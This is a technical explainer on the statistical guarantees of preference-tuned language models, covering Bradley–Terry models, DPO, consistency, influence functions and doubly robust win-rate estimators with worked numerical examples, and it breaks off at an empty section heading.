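# What asymptotic consistency promises about preference-tuned language models

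## Preference tuning and the vocabulary of large-sample statistics

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model, in which developers adjust the model's output probabilities using judgments about which of two responses is better. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and usually after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Comparisons are useful because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. Statisticians treat preference tuning as an estimation problem, and they describe several of the methods they have developed for it as "consistent", "doubly robust" or "semiparametrically efficient". Each term has an exact meaning that depends on a particular quantity, a list of assumptions, and a limit in which the number of observations grows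 without end.

### Preference records and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference record consists of a prompt, two responses and one label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. The label records only that choice, not how much better the response was or why.

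In symbols, a record is (X, Y, Y′, Z), where Z = 1 if the annotator prefers Y to Y′ and Z = 0 otherwise. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, state the usual assumptions that the n records are independent draws from one distribution and that, for each prompt, a reference policy π_ref generates both responses independently. A policy is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. The preference function g(x, y, y′) is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ given the prompt x. The South African example fits these assumptions poorly because its two responses came from different models, so π_ref would have to be a mixture of models whose probabilities may be unavailable. Xu and colleagues note that the reference policy is not always known.

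Most methods restrict g through the Bradley–Terry model, under which every response has a numerical reward r(x, y) and only the difference in rewards matters:

g(x, y, y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, the response with the higher reward has about a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no probability, and we cannot determine that amount from any number of comparisons.

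The formula is also more restrictive than it looks. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each rate implies a reward gap of 1, and the gaps add, so the formula requires annotators to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 73%, no reward function fits, even though the preferences put A, B and C in a sensible order. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, base a measure of misspecification on this triangle condition and point out that a larger model does not repair a violation.

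### From records to a tuned policy

The older route from records to a policy has two steps. Developers first fit a reward model by maximum likelihood: writing y_w for the preferred response in a record and y_l for the other, they choose r to make the average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) as large as possible. They then adjust the policy to maximise

E[r(X, Y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with Y drawn from π,

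where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] over responses from π. The penalty keeps the tuned policy near the responses on which the reward model had data, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Developers usually carry out this second step by reinforcement learning, which gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

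The second step has an exact solution on paper. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from it:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. To see why this is the maximum, substitute it into the objective. For a given prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π_r.

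The optimal policy depends heavily on β. Suppose a prompt has two responses, equally likely under the reference policy, with a reward gap of 1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 99.995% of the time with β = 0.1, even though annotators' preferences are identical in the two cases. "The best policy" in a theorem is therefore the best for a penalty that the developer picked. The formula also gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under π_ref, whatever its reward.

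Direct preference optimization, or DPO, runs the formula backwards. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, and what remains involves only policies. DPO then fits the policy in one step, by minimising the average over records of

−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

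DPO fits the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, with the reward written in terms of the policy. Rafailov and colleagues infer that DPO inherits properties of that model, "such as consistencies under suitable assumption of the preference data distribution". They do not state the assumptions at that point but refer to earlier work.

Other methods target the win rate instead, which is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π_ref, averaged over prompts. We can write it as p(π) = E[g(X, Y, Y′)], with Y from π and Y′ from π_ref. The definition needs no reward function, and the reference policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself. Xu and colleagues estimate the win rate and then maximise it, again minus a KL penalty.

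The choice between rewards and win rates affects the resulting policy. Liu and colleagues describe a family of objectives, due to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, that covers both. Each objective averages some increasing function of the preference probability and subtracts the penalty. Using the probability itself gives the win rate, and using its log-odds gives DPO's policy if the Bradley–Terry model holds. If one response wins 99% of comparisons and another wins 99.9%, the second is better by 0.009 on the probability scale and by 2.3 on the log-odds scale. With the same β, using log-odds therefore shifts the policy much more strongly towards the 99.9% response. Two consistent methods can thus converge to different policies on the same data.

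### Estimating a single win rate

The statistical terms are easiest to define for a problem without training. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the win rate of a finished policy π against π_ref. The developer draws n prompts, samples one response from each policy for every prompt, and asks an annotator to choose between them. Let Z_i = 1 when the annotator prefers the response from π on prompt i, and 0 otherwise.

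The target is ψ = P(Z = 1), the win rate over the whole population of prompts, responses and annotators. *Semiparametric Doubly Robust Targeted Double Machine Learning* (Kennedy, 2022), a review of estimation theory aimed at causal inference, defines a target as a map from the distribution of the data to a number. The target exists before anyone collects a sample. An estimator is a rule that turns a sample into a guess at the target. Here, the estimator is the share of wins in the sample, ψ̂ = (Z_1 + … + Z_n)/n.

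An estimator ψ̂ of ψ is consistent if, for every margin ε > 0, the probability that |ψ̂ − ψ| exceeds ε goes to zero as n grows. The share of wins is consistent by the law of large numbers. A rule that returns 1 for any sample smaller than a billion labels and the share of wins otherwise is also consistent, because consistency only constrains an estimator in the limit and doesn't guarantee accuracy at any particular sample size.

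A convergence rate describes how fast an estimate's error shrinks as the data grow, which consistency leaves unspecified. If the true win rate is ψ, the standard deviation of the share of wins in n labels is √(ψ(1 − ψ)/n). At a true win rate of 0.6, that is about 0.049 with 100 labels and 0.0049 with 10,000. Statisticians call this the root-n rate, and under it halving the error takes four times the data. The error shrinks more slowly when estimating a whole function. For a function of d variables with s degrees of smoothness, Kennedy quotes a best achievable worst-case mean squared error proportional to n^(−1/(1 + d/2s)). With ten variables and s = 1, halving the root mean squared error takes 4,096 times the data. Estimating a reward function over all prompts and responses is a problem of this slower kind unless strong assumptions simplify it. A win rate is one number, and Kennedy stresses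 that single-number summaries can reach the root-n rate even when the functions behind them cannot.

Asymptotic normality describes the shape of the remaining error. For the share of wins,

√n(ψ̂ − ψ) ⇒ N(0, ψ(1 − ψ)),

where the arrow denotes convergence in distribution. This is what licenses the usual confidence interval: 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons give roughly 0.57 to 0.63. Liu and colleagues give the matching result for maximum-likelihood scores in the Bradley–Terry model, with the inverse of the Fisher information (a measure of how much the comparisons reveal about the scores) as the variance.

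Comparing estimators by their limiting variance can mislead, as a trick due to Joseph Hodges shows. Applied to win rates, his estimator reports the share of wins but returns exactly 0.5 whenever that share is within n^(−1/4) of 0.5, where n is the number of labels. If the tuned policy and the reference are equally good, the estimator's limiting variance is zero. But with 10,000 labels, it returns 0.5 for any share between 0.4 and 0.6. A policy with a true win rate of 0.55 would almost certainly get a score of 0.5, even though its win rate is ten standard errors above one half.

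Regularity excludes estimators such as Hodges' rule. *Efficient estimation of measures of functional dependence* (Dette and Han, 2026) calls an estimator regular if its limiting error distribution stays the same when the truth moves by an amount of order 1/√n. For the win rate, if the truth at sample size n is ψ_n = ψ + h/√n, then √n(ψ̂ − ψ_n) must have the same limiting distribution for every h. The share of wins meets this condition, but Hodges' rule fails it at ψ = 0.5, because its scaled error there is −h, which can be arbitrarily large.

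Regular estimators have a smallest possible limiting variance. By a theorem of Jaroslav Hájek that Dette and Han restate, the limiting error of any regular estimator is the sum of a normal variable with that minimum variance and independent noise. A regular estimator is efficient if the noise is zero. The minimum is the variance of the efficient influence function, which measures how much the target moves when one observation gains a little weight. For the win rate ψ, that function is Z − ψ and the minimum is ψ(1 − ψ), which the share of wins attains.

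The minimum variance depends on the assumptions as well as the target. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding and half are casual chat, with win rates of 0.9 and 0.3. The overall win rate is 0.6, and the minimum variance for someone who sees only the labels is 0.24/n. A developer who knows the half-and-half split and records the type of each prompt can average the two groups' win rates with equal weight, which reduces the variance to 0.15/n. A thousand labels then give the same precision as 1,600 would with the plain share of wins, which is still consistent but no longer efficient. Kennedy states the general principle that ruling out more distributions in advance never makes a target harder to estimate. If the developer has the split wrong, the weighted average converges to the wrong number, however small its variance.

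The problem is harder in preference tuning than in this example because the labels compare two responses from π_ref, while the target concerns a policy π that produced neither. Estimators for that case need a model of the preference function, the reference policy, or both.

### What "consistent" can mean

An estimate is consistent, in the textbook sense defined above, if it converges to its target. Xu and colleagues use the word this way when they show that their win-rate estimator is doubly robust, meaning it stays consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct.

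A training method is also called consistent when the policy it produces converges to the best policy. This is a stronger requirement, because training searches over many policies at once. If 1,000 candidate policies all have a true win rate of 0.5 and each is scored on 100 fresh labels, every estimate is unbiased with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the highest will typically be near 0.66. A developer who picks the top scorer is therefore selecting mostly for luck. With a fixed list of candidates, this problem shrinks as labels accumulate. For the continuous families of policies that neural networks define, proving consistency requires some limit on how complex the family is.

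Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, proves a consistency result. The target is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence from the reference policy, π_ref. The function that converts reward differences into preference probabilities can be any unknown increasing curve, with Bradley–Terry as one case. For the first of the paper's three methods, the distance between the learned policy and the target goes to zero in probability, with no stated rate. The proof assumes that the divergence limit binds, the policy family contains the target and satisfies a complexity condition, the data cover the responses that π_ref can produce, and the preference probabilities determine the policy.

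A third usage concerns the loss function and involves no sample. Training minimises a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss in DPO, while the error of interest may be the share of pairs that the model ranks wrongly. A loss is consistent for that error if driving the loss to its minimum also drives the error to its minimum. Wills and colleagues show this for the logistic loss and a measure they call contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the tuned policy gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other response than π_ref does. Accuracy falls short of the optimum by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. An excess loss of 0.01 guarantees accuracy within about 14 percentage points of the optimum, and guaranteeing accuracy within one point requires an excess loss of 0.00005. They add that both responses can lose probability while their ratio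 improves, so high accuracy on this measure does not establish that the model generates better responses.

That result compares the loss with the best value over all possible functions, which is the classical notion of Bayes-consistency. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that this notion gives no guarantee for a restricted set of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. They use H-consistency instead, where H is the restricted set.

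Outside statistics, consistency often means that a model answers the same way when a prompt changes in ways that should not matter. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains models to behave identically when a user adds a leading question or jailbreak text. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tests the property with paraphrases and finds that models frequently answer a question correctly and then fail on a rewording of it. This property has no logical connection to the consistency in theorems on preference tuning, which concern estimates, policies and losses. A model that replies "yes" to everything is perfectly consistent across prompts, and a policy learned by a consistent method can still change its answer with the wording if the best policy on the stated average does so.

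### Questions to put to a guarantee

Rafailov and colleagues say that DPO enjoys "consistencies", but this remark leaves out almost everything a reader would need to interpret it: the target, the assumptions, the average used as the measure, and the sample size.

For DPO, the target is the reward function, up to a shift for each prompt, or equivalently the policy π_r for the chosen β. The truth of the model's statements matters only to the extent that annotators reward it. Liu and colleagues ask whose reward should be the target when annotators disagree: an average utility, one for a subgroup, a personalised one or a robust aggregate. More labels will not settle that question, because each choice defines a different target.

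The "suitable" assumptions must include the Bradley–Terry formula, a family of policies that contains π_r, and coverage, which means that every response the tuned policy may give appears often enough in the data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, express coverage as a bound on the average ratio between a policy's probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. If the tuned policy gives some response half the time and the data-collecting policy gave it once in a thousand, the ratio for that response is 500. Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. A developer can secure coverage of the reference policy's own responses by sampling both responses in each comparison from it, as Kallus notes. Data can refute the Bradley–Terry formula by violating the triangle condition. Whether a given neural network family contains the best policy is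 much harder to establish.

Every quantity defined so far is an average over prompts, and an average can be accurate even if the policy does badly on some of them. Suppose a policy loses every comparison on one kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 of the population. Those losses lower the win rate by at most 0.0001. At a win rate near 0.6, the developer would need 24 million labels to reduce the standard error to that size. An efficient estimator of the win rate doesn't solve this problem, because the failure barely changes the win rate itself.

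The remark about DPO gives no sample size, and neither does Kallus's rate-free theorem. Even a theorem with a rate usually leaves out the constant that multiplies it. A finite-sample guarantee, by contrast, holds for the number of observations in hand. With 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the normal approximation gave an interval of 0.57 to 0.63. Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't rely on a large-sample limit, gives 0.53 to 0.67 at the same 95% level. Consistency alone gives neither interval, because a consistent estimator can have an error of any size at 1,000 labels.

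## Theorems on estimating a policy's win rate

Estimating a tuned policy's win rate from old comparisons resembles a problem in medical statistics. A researcher has records of patients whose doctors chose treatments by habit, and wants to know what the average outcome would have been if the doctors had followed a different rule. In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the patient, the response to the treatment, and the annotator's label to the outcome. The reference policy π_ref corresponds to the doctors' habits, and the tuned policy π to the different rule. Both problems require what statisticians call nuisance models, which describe things that are not of interest in themselves, such as how doctors choose treatments or how annotators judge a pair of responses. The theorems on win rates describe how errors in the nuisance models affect the final estimate.

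### How one observation moves a target

Because a target is a function of the data distribution, we can ask how it changes when the distribution shifts slightly. Take a distribution P and shift a small weight ε onto a single observation o. The influence function is the derivative of the target with respect to that weight:

φ(o; P) = d/dε ψ((1 − ε)P + ε·δ_o), at ε = 0,

where δ_o is the distribution that puts all its probability on o.

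Suppose a policy has win rate θ and the target is θ², the probability that it wins two independent comparisons. Shifting weight ε onto a record with label z changes the win rate to (1 − ε)θ + εz. The record's influence is the derivative of the squared win rate at ε = 0, which is 2θ(z − θ). At θ = 0.6, a win has an influence of 0.48 and a loss has an influence of −0.72. Wins make up 60% of the population and losses 40%, so the mean influence is zero, as it is for every influence function.

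Now suppose the developer has a rough model in which the win rate is 0.5, and computes the target from the model. This is a plug-in estimate. It gives 0.25, while the truth is 0.36. Kennedy writes the error of a plug-in estimate as a kind of Taylor series, which statisticians name after Richard von Mises:

ψ(P̃) − ψ(P) = −E[φ(O; P̃)] + R₂.

Here P̃ is the fitted distribution, the expectation is over the true distribution P, and R₂ contains only squares and products of errors. The first term on the right is the first-order bias, which we can estimate because it is the population average of a function we can compute for each record. Adding the sample average of φ(O_i; P̃) to the plug-in estimate therefore removes the bias to first order. *Data-Driven Influence Functions for Optimization-Based Causal Inference* (Jordan, Wang and Zhou, 2022) gives this "one-step estimator" as the general recipe.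 In the example, the influence function under the rough model is 2 × 0.5 × (z − 0.5), which averages 0.1 when the true win rate is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 0.35, so the error falls from 0.11 to 0.01, the square of the model's own error.

The efficient influence function thus gives both the minimum asymptotic variance for regular estimators and the correction to the plug-in estimate. Kennedy notes that when the analyst places no restrictions on the distribution, a target has only one influence function, so the one used in the correction is automatically the efficient one.

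Machine-learning researchers also use "influence function" for a way of tracing a model's output to its training examples. They ask how a trained network's parameters, and hence the probability of some answer, would change if a particular training example had carried more weight. This usage comes from robust statistics. *Estimating Structural Target Functions using Machine Learning and Influence Functions* (2020) explains that, in that field, an estimator's influence function measures its sensitivity to outliers. The influence function in this section is a property of the target and does not identify which examples caused an output.

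### From missing outcomes to language models

Current methods build on two lines of work from the early 1990s. In 1993, Peter Bickel and colleagues published a general theory of efficient estimation for problems where some of the unknowns are whole functions. A year later, James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao published estimators for regression with incomplete data. In its simplest form, their approach averages the regression's predictions for everyone, then adds the average prediction error among the people whose outcomes are known, weighting each error by the inverse of the probability of observing that person. Kang and Schafer (2008) point out in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that survey statisticians had used the same formula since 1976. It is a one-step estimator and is doubly robust, meaning that it converges to the population mean if either the regression or the model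 of the observation probabilities is correct.

In 2018, Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for machine learning, called double machine learning. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (2026) identifies its two main parts as an influence-function correction, which removes first-order sensitivity to errors in the nuisance models, and sample splitting, which limits the bias from overfitting them. The analyst can then fit the nuisance models with almost any method, including neural networks.

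Kennedy's review contains the case closest to language models. A patient's treatment is drawn at random from a distribution that the analyst chooses, and a policy is such a distribution over responses. The influence function for the average outcome combines a model's predicted outcomes under the new distribution with a weighted prediction error. The weight is the treatment's probability under the new distribution divided by its probability under the one that produced the data.

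Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, applied this to text with numerical outcomes. Each of their records holds one text t_i and one reader's response u_i, such as a rating. The target is the average response if random readers saw texts from the tuned policy π. In essence, their estimate is

the average of [π(t_i)/ρ(t_i)] · [u_i − m̂(t_i)] over the records, plus the average of m̂(t) over new texts from π,

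where ρ(t) is the probability that the study assigned text t to a reader and m̂ predicts a reader's response. They prove that the estimate is unbiased if either ρ or m̂ is correct, provided that any fitted version comes from a separate sample. In a study that assigns texts at random, the researchers know ρ, so the prediction model can be badly wrong. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained m̂ on ratings with their signs reversed. Tuning on the predictions alone then produced significantly worse texts, while the doubly robust method did not suffer.

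Adding the prediction model does not always help. On a dataset of texts about the Hong Kong protests, where readers' opinions were hard to predict, the version with weights alone outperformed the doubly robust one. This fits Lin and colleagues' variance formula, under which the addition helps if m̂ predicts better than a constant and the developer draws many new texts. Their guarantee also requires that ρ be positive wherever π is. A study that assigns texts from a fixed corpus gives zero probability to everything outside it, while a language model gives some probability to almost any string. Lin and colleagues expect this mismatch to matter little after the language model is fine-tuned on the corpus. The unbiasedness result also depends on knowing ρ exactly, but in their experiments they replaced the known ρ with probabilities from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model.

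### Three estimators for comparisons

Xu and colleagues extend the method to pairs of responses from π_ref to estimate the win rate p(π). The two nuisance models are ĝ, an estimate of the preference function g, and π̂_ref, an estimate of the reference policy.

The direct estimator draws new responses from π and lets the preference model compare them with the recorded ones:

p̂_DM = (1/n) Σ_i ½ { E[ĝ(X_i, y, Y_i)] + E[ĝ(X_i, y, Y_i′)] }, with y drawn from π.

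The importance-weighted estimator needs no preference model. It reweights the recorded responses so that they resemble draws from π:

p̂_IS = (1/n) Σ_i ½ { w(Y_i) Z_i + w(Y_i′)(1 − Z_i) }, where w(y) = π(y | X_i)/π̂_ref(y | X_i).

The doubly robust estimator starts from the direct one and adds weighted residuals, the gaps between the labels and the model's predictions:

p̂_DR = p̂_DM + (1/n) Σ_i ½ { w(Y_i) − w(Y_i′) } { Z_i − ĝ(X_i, Y_i, Y_i′) }.

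If ĝ is correct, the residuals average to zero for every pair of responses, so the weights add no bias even if they are wrong. If π̂_ref is correct, the weighted residuals average to exactly the true win rate minus the direct estimate.

A small example with one prompt and two possible responses, A and B, shows the cancellation. The reference policy gives each response with probability 0.5, the tuned policy gives A with probability 0.9, and annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time. The true win rate is 0.62, counting identical responses as half a win. The table shows what each estimator converges to under various errors in the nuisance models.

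| ĝ: probability of preferring A to B | π̂_ref: probability of A | Direct | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.5 (correct) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.6 (wrong) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 (wrong) | 0.2 (very wrong) | 0.54 | 1.48 | 0.76 |

When both models have moderate errors, the doubly robust estimate is much closer to the truth than either of the others. But if the reference model's error is large, the correction overshoots so far that the direct estimate would have been more accurate without it.

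The cancellation also requires that the probabilities ĝ gives to the two orders of a pair add up to one. A Bradley–Terry model meets this condition by construction, but a language model acting as judge may favour whichever response comes first. If its two probabilities add up to 1.1 on average, the doubly robust estimate is too high by 0.05, even with a perfect reference model and unlimited data. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders removes this error.

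### The error decomposition

Xu and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives the mean squared error of p̂_DR when the nuisance models are independent of the n records and a coverage condition holds. Write V for the variance of a single record's contribution when both nuisance models are exact. The mean squared error is then

V/n + O(‖ĝ − g‖/n) + O(‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖/n) + O(‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖² · ‖ĝ − g‖²).

The double bars denote root mean squared error over data from the reference policy, and O(·) means "at most a constant times". V/n is the efficiency bound. The next two terms are extra variance from using imperfect nuisance models, and they shrink as records accumulate. The last term is squared bias, which does not contain n and is small when the product of the two nuisance errors is small.

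Under the coverage condition, the mean squared error of p̂_DR goes to zero as n goes to infinity if either π̂_ref or ĝ is correctly specified, so p̂_DR is consistent (Corollary 3). Under the same condition, the ratio of the mean squared error to the efficiency bound goes to one if ‖π̂_ref/π_ref − 1‖ and ‖ĝ − g‖ both go to zero and their product is o(n^(−1/2)), meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/√n (Corollary 4).

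In Corollary 3, "correctly specified" has to mean more than it usually does, which is that the family of models contains the truth. A member of that family fitted to finite data still has some error. If the developer downloads a preference model and never updates it, that error stays the same however many records are averaged. The bias disappears only if one of the nuisance models is exact or improves as n grows.

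Suppose both nuisance errors are 0.1. If the unstated constant is one, the bias can then be of order 0.01. With 10,000 labels, the standard error of a win rate near 0.6 is about 0.005 in the simplest case. A bias of 0.01 is twice that, so a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true win rate only about half the time. With 1,000 labels, the wider interval contains it about 90% of the time, and with a million labels, almost never. More labels narrow the interval but don't reduce the bias unless the developer also uses them to improve ĝ, or improves the reference model by other means.

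The correction's main practical advantage is that Corollary 4 allows the nuisance models to learn slowly. The product condition holds if each model's error shrinks a little faster than n^(−1/4). At 10,000 records, that benchmark is 0.1 for each model, while a single uncorrected model would need an error well below 0.01 for its bias to be negligible. But n^(−1/4) is still demanding for complicated functions. By the worst-case rate that Kennedy quotes, a function of ten variables needs more than five degrees of smoothness to reach it, and it is unclear what the equivalent smoothness requirement would be for a preference function defined on prompts and pairs of responses.

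A doubly robust estimate can be consistent even when its confidence interval is unreliable. Suppose the preference model's error stays at 0.1 however much data there is, while the reference model's error shrinks like n^(−1/4). The bias goes to zero, as Corollary 3 requires, but more slowly than the standard error. It is about 0.01, or two standard errors, at 10,000 records, and about 0.003, or six standard errors, at a million. The usual interval therefore becomes less and less likely to contain the true win rate. For causal targets, *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness* (2024) shows that, without additional conditions, no interval can be valid at the root-n rate when only one nuisance model converges.

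A more sophisticated formula would not necessarily help. *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (2023) studies what an analyst can achieve while treating the nuisance models as black boxes. If the analyst knows how smooth the underlying functions are, higher-order corrections can use that knowledge to improve greatly on one-step estimators. Without it, much less improvement is possible. *Optimal use of a black-box learner in semiparametric estimation* (2026) proves that no estimator can guarantee a uniformly smaller error rate from bounds on the nuisance errors alone. These results concern causal targets rather than win rates, but the bias has a similar form, and the smoothness of a neural network's preference function is hard to determine.

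### Keeping the labels separate

Theorem 2 requires nuisance models that are independent of the records being averaged. If a large network has memorised the labels in those records, its predictions equal the labels, so every residual is zero and so is the correction. This leaves the direct estimate with all its bias, even though the zero residuals make the preference model look perfect.

Cross-fitting avoids this while still using every record. The developer splits 10,000 records into five parts, fits the nuisance models on four of them, and computes the correction on the remaining 2,000 records. The developer repeats this for each part and averages the five results, so no record is used to correct a model that was fitted on it. Comparisons that share a prompt should stay in the same part, because otherwise a model may be corrected on answers it was fitted to. The nuisance models must be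 fitted five times, which takes little compute for a regression but a lot for a large language model.

Xu and colleagues assume external nuisance models in their theorems and mention cross-fitting as the alternative. In their slides on the method, *Doubly robust alignment for LLMs*, Xu, Ye and colleagues add that they usually use a pre-trained or supervised fine-tuned model as π̂_ref. Such a model is independent of the labels only if its training data excluded them. For one dialogue experiment, they fine-tuned the reference model on both the preferred and rejected responses from the preference dataset itself. Training on both leaves out which response won, but π̂_ref still depends on the recorded responses.

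### Efficient for one policy

The efficiency result applies to the win rate of a single policy fixed before the analyst looks at the records. It does not extend to the policy the developer selects for having the highest p̂_DR, because that estimate is likely to be high partly by chance. Xu and colleagues' separate regret bounds need a further condition on the complexity of the policy class.

The bound also depends on whether the developer knows the reference policy, π_ref. Xu and colleagues derive the bound for an unknown π_ref, so their formula compares π with the opponents in the data. A developer who knows π_ref can average over all its possible responses instead. In the two-response example, this lowers the variance per record from 0.062 to 0.051, so the estimator in Corollary 4 is no longer efficient. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) averages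 over both responses in this way. It derives a doubly robust estimator of the win rates of policies that sample N responses and return the one with the highest score.

More importantly, knowing π_ref makes the reference error zero, so the bias term disappears and p̂_DR is unbiased at every sample size, however poor the preference model is. Developers know π_ref if they generate the comparisons from their own model and keep the exact model and sampling settings. The variance remains, and it can be very large for long texts.

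### Coverage over 200 tokens

The coverage condition in Theorem 2 requires the ratios π/π_ref and π/π̂_ref to stay below some constant. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to nearly every response, so these ratios are finite for nearly every response, but they can be very large. A response is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the tuned policy makes each token in a response 1.05 times as likely as the reference policy does, for example 42% instead of 40%, then π/π_ref for a 200-token response is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

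The constant then matters more than the rate. In their appendix, Xu and colleagues write the upper limit on the ratio as 1/ε. Their bias bound is proportional to 1/ε, and the extra variance terms grow like 1/ε^1.5. With a limit of 17,000 and nuisance errors of 0.1, the bias bound is of order 170, while the quantity being estimated lies between zero and one. The actual bias may be far smaller, but the theorem cannot establish that.

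Extreme ratios need not ruin the estimate if they are rare enough, so the average squared ratio is a better guide than the maximum ratio. Under the reference policy, that average equals the average ratio under π, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least e^KL, where KL is the divergence of π from π_ref. If the divergence is 5, which is 0.025 per token over 200 tokens, the average squared ratio is at least 148. If annotators also split about 60–40 on typical pairs, the efficient estimator p̂_DR has a standard error of at least 0.04 with 10,000 labels, even when both nuisance models are exact. The same number of fresh comparisons of the tuned policy's own responses would give a standard error of 0.005.

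Some policies avoid the problem. If a developer draws N responses from the policy that produced the recorded ones and returns the best-scoring one, the probability of returning any given response is at most N times the probability of drawing it once, so the ratio cannot exceed N, whatever the response's length. The ratio has no such limit for policies that have changed through training.

Xu and colleagues clip large ratios. In their evaluation experiments they cap the ratio at 100 when the reference model is correct and at 40 when it is wrong. In training they keep the ratio between 0.04 and 2.5. A response with a true ratio of 17,000 receives less than 1% of its proper weight under the cap of 100. Clipping controls the variance, but the theorem describes the estimator without clipping.

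Clipping weakens double robustness. If the preference model is correct, the clipped estimator remains consistent because the residuals still average zero under any weights. If only the reference policy is correct, a fixed cap makes the weights wrong, and some of the preference model's bias remains however large the sample is. A cap that rises with the number of records could restore consistency. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that, even after clipping, high variance may remain a concern when the two policies differ substantially.

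### When both models are slightly wrong

Corollary 3 covers the case where one nuisance model is correct. In practice both are likely to be somewhat wrong, and statisticians have argued over that case for two decades. Heejung Bang and Robins recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use in 2005, arguing that they give the analyst "two chances to get nearly correct inferences". Kang and Schafer tested this in a simulation where both models look reasonable but neither is correct.

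Kang and Schafer's target was a population mean of 210, with about half the outcomes missing. The outcomes and the probabilities of observing them depended on four variables, but the analyst saw only distorted versions of those variables. Ordinary diagnostics gave little sign that the resulting models were wrong. In a typical sample, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and the fitted values from the wrong models had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct ones. Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size and recorded the errors below.

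| Method, with both models wrong | Root mean squared error, n = 200 | Root mean squared error, n = 1,000 | Median absolute error, n = 200 | Median absolute error, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 3.26 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| Weighting alone | 8.35 | 12.10 | 3.32 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust (regression plus weighted residuals) | 12.96 | 157.21 | 3.54 | 5.32 |

The doubly robust estimator got worse with more data. Larger samples were more likely to contain a person whose estimated probability of being observed was close to zero, and that person's residual then received a huge weight. The median errors show that the problem affected more than a few extreme samples. When either model was correct, the same estimator had almost no bias, as the theory predicts. Kang and Schafer also tried other doubly robust formulas, some much more stable, but none did better than plain regression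 when both models were wrong.

The replies mostly disputed how far the example generalises. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2008), in *Comment*, traced the failure to highly variable weights, a danger they had warned about in print years earlier. They accepted that an estimator based on the outcome model alone may be preferable when the weights vary that much. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, defended weighting on the grounds that regression extrapolates to unfamiliar cases without any visible sign, while large weights at least show the analyst that the estimate is uncertain.

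Both replies are relevant to language models, where small changes to each token's probability can produce a ratio of 17,000. For a policy that has moved far from the reference, the condition under which Robins and colleagues would consider dropping the weights will probably be normal. The direct estimator needs no weights, but it relies on the preference model's predictions for responses unlike any in its training data, which is the hidden extrapolation Tan describes. A developer can compute both estimates and inspect the largest weights. If the estimates differ because of a few records, the old comparisons contain too little information about the new policy, and it is better to collect new labels on that policy's own responses.

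## Theorems on correcting AI-generated labels with human ones

Collecting fresh human labels on a tuned policy's own responses avoids the problems of reweighting old ones, but it is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model to choose between the two responses. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators, developers now use such labels to compare models, train reward models and filter synthetic data. AI judges make systematic errors, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first, and collecting more AI labels doesn't cancel these errors. But if human annotators also label a small sample of the records, a developer can estimate the judge's bias and subtract it.

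### Correcting a win rate

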